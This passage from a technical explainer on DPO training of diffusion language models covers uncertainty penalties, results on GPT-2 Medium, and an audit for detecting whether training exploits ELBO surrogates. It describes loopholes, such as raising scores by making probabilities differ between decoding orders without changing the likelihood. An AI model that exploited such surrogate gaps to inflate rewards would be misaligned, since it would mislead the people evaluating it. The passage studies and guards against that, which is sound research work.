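An uncertain preferred answer makes the update smaller, but an uncertain rejected answer makes it larger. Because two similar uncertainties cancel, Houliston and colleagues prefer a version that multiplies each answer's implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $u$ is the answer's uncertainty and $\tau$ is a constant. They choose $\tau$ so that this factor is, for example, 1.3 at average uncertainty. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so if both answers in a pair have average uncertainty, the factor makes the pair's first update 1.3 times as large.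 The penalty restrains training later, when the margin grows faster and reduces the pair's weight.

The tests of these penalties used GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million parameters, and about 161,000 pairs of conversations. Five reward models supplied the uncertainties. The table gives average rewards for answers to 500 test prompts and for the 50 prompts with the most uncertain pairs.

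| Training | All prompts | Most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| DPO | 0.00 | −0.27 |
| Additive penalty, 30 percent | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| Multiplicative penalty, 30 percent | 0.10 | −0.08 |

The standard errors are between 0.01 and 0.02, so the multiplicative penalty's lead is larger than sampling error would explain. But the ensemble that supplied the uncertainties also scored the answers, so the scores would not reveal mistakes that its members share. The ensemble ranked only 67 percent of test pairs correctly.

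The additive formula can cancel the surrogate's error if the uncertainty refers to the likelihood instead. With ELBOs in the margin, setting $u=\beta\,\Delta D$, where $\Delta D$ is the change in an answer's gap since the start of training, recovers exact DPO. This works only if training also differentiates $u$, but in Houliston and colleagues' method, $u$ comes from separate reward models and is constant with respect to the model being trained.

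In the earlier example, where the gap on a rejected answer widens by 10 nats, a constant correction raises the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.12 to the correct 0.50. But the update still follows the ELBO's gradient, so it still pushes the gap wider, about four times as strongly as it would without the correction.

Differentiating half the variance as an estimate of the gap would create a new loophole, because training could raise the scores of preferred answers by making their probabilities differ more between orders. For example, if an update changes a preferred answer's probabilities under two orders from 0.25 each to 0.49 and 0.01, the ELBO plus half the variance rises from −1.39 to −0.77, although the likelihood hasn't changed.

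Training time is another reason to keep such measures out of the loss. Wang and colleagues found that a method that backpropagates through every decoding step took 7.5 minutes per update on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 0.6 minutes for SPG. Developers can avoid both problems by computing a measure only at a few checkpoints and never optimizing it.

### An audit on fixed answers

An audit of DPO could follow 50 preference pairs through training, half of them from the training data and half held out:

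1. Before training, choose 20 random orders for each answer and use the same ones at every checkpoint, so that changes in the scores come from the model.
2. At each checkpoint, record the surrogate that training uses, the ELBO from the 20 orders, half the variance between them, and $\mathcal L_{20}$.
3. Compute the exact likelihood of the same answers under the decoder that users will run, if its rule is deterministic.
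4. Sample new answers to a separate set of prompts and score them with a program or with people, not with the surrogate.

For 256-token answers, the second step takes 512,000 forward passes per checkpoint, or about 2.6 million for five checkpoints. LLaDA 1.5 used about 11.2 million forward passes to score 350,000 pairs with eight masks and two models, so the audit would add less than a quarter to that total.

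The third step takes much less computation. Turok and colleagues consider exact scoring too computationally demanding for monitoring training on long sequences, but scoring 100 fixed answers takes only 12,800 passes if the decoder takes 128 steps. Under a confidence rule, the order for the same answer may change as the model changes, so an individual score can jump between checkpoints, and averages over many answers are more reliable.

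The next table shows how to read the results.

| Explanation | ELBOs | Variance between orders | Likelihood under the decoder | Reward of new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended learning | Fall on rejected answers | Steady | Falls on rejected answers | Rises |
| Exploitation | Fall on rejected answers | Grows mainly on rejected answers | Changes much less than the ELBO | Stalls or falls |
| DPO's own fault | Fall on both | Steady | Falls on both | Rises, then may fall |
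| General damage to the model | Fall on both | Grows on both | Falls on both | Falls |

Real runs will probably mix these patterns. The change in variance matters more than its starting level because a constant gap cancels in the margin.

For online reinforcement learning, the fixed set would be wrong answers from the first batches. Each checkpoint would also need new wrong answers, because the model may stop producing the early ones while the gap widens on others.

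Growing disagreement between orders still does not prove exploitation, because training on exact likelihoods can also produce it. To compare the two directly, two copies of a model with blocks of four tokens could start from the same weights and train on the same pairs, one with exact likelihoods from the 15 passes per block and the other with ELBOs. If the gap on rejected answers grew more in the ELBO copy, and its new answers were worse at the same distance from the starting model, the surrogate would be the likely cause. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the difference was larger than expected by chance.
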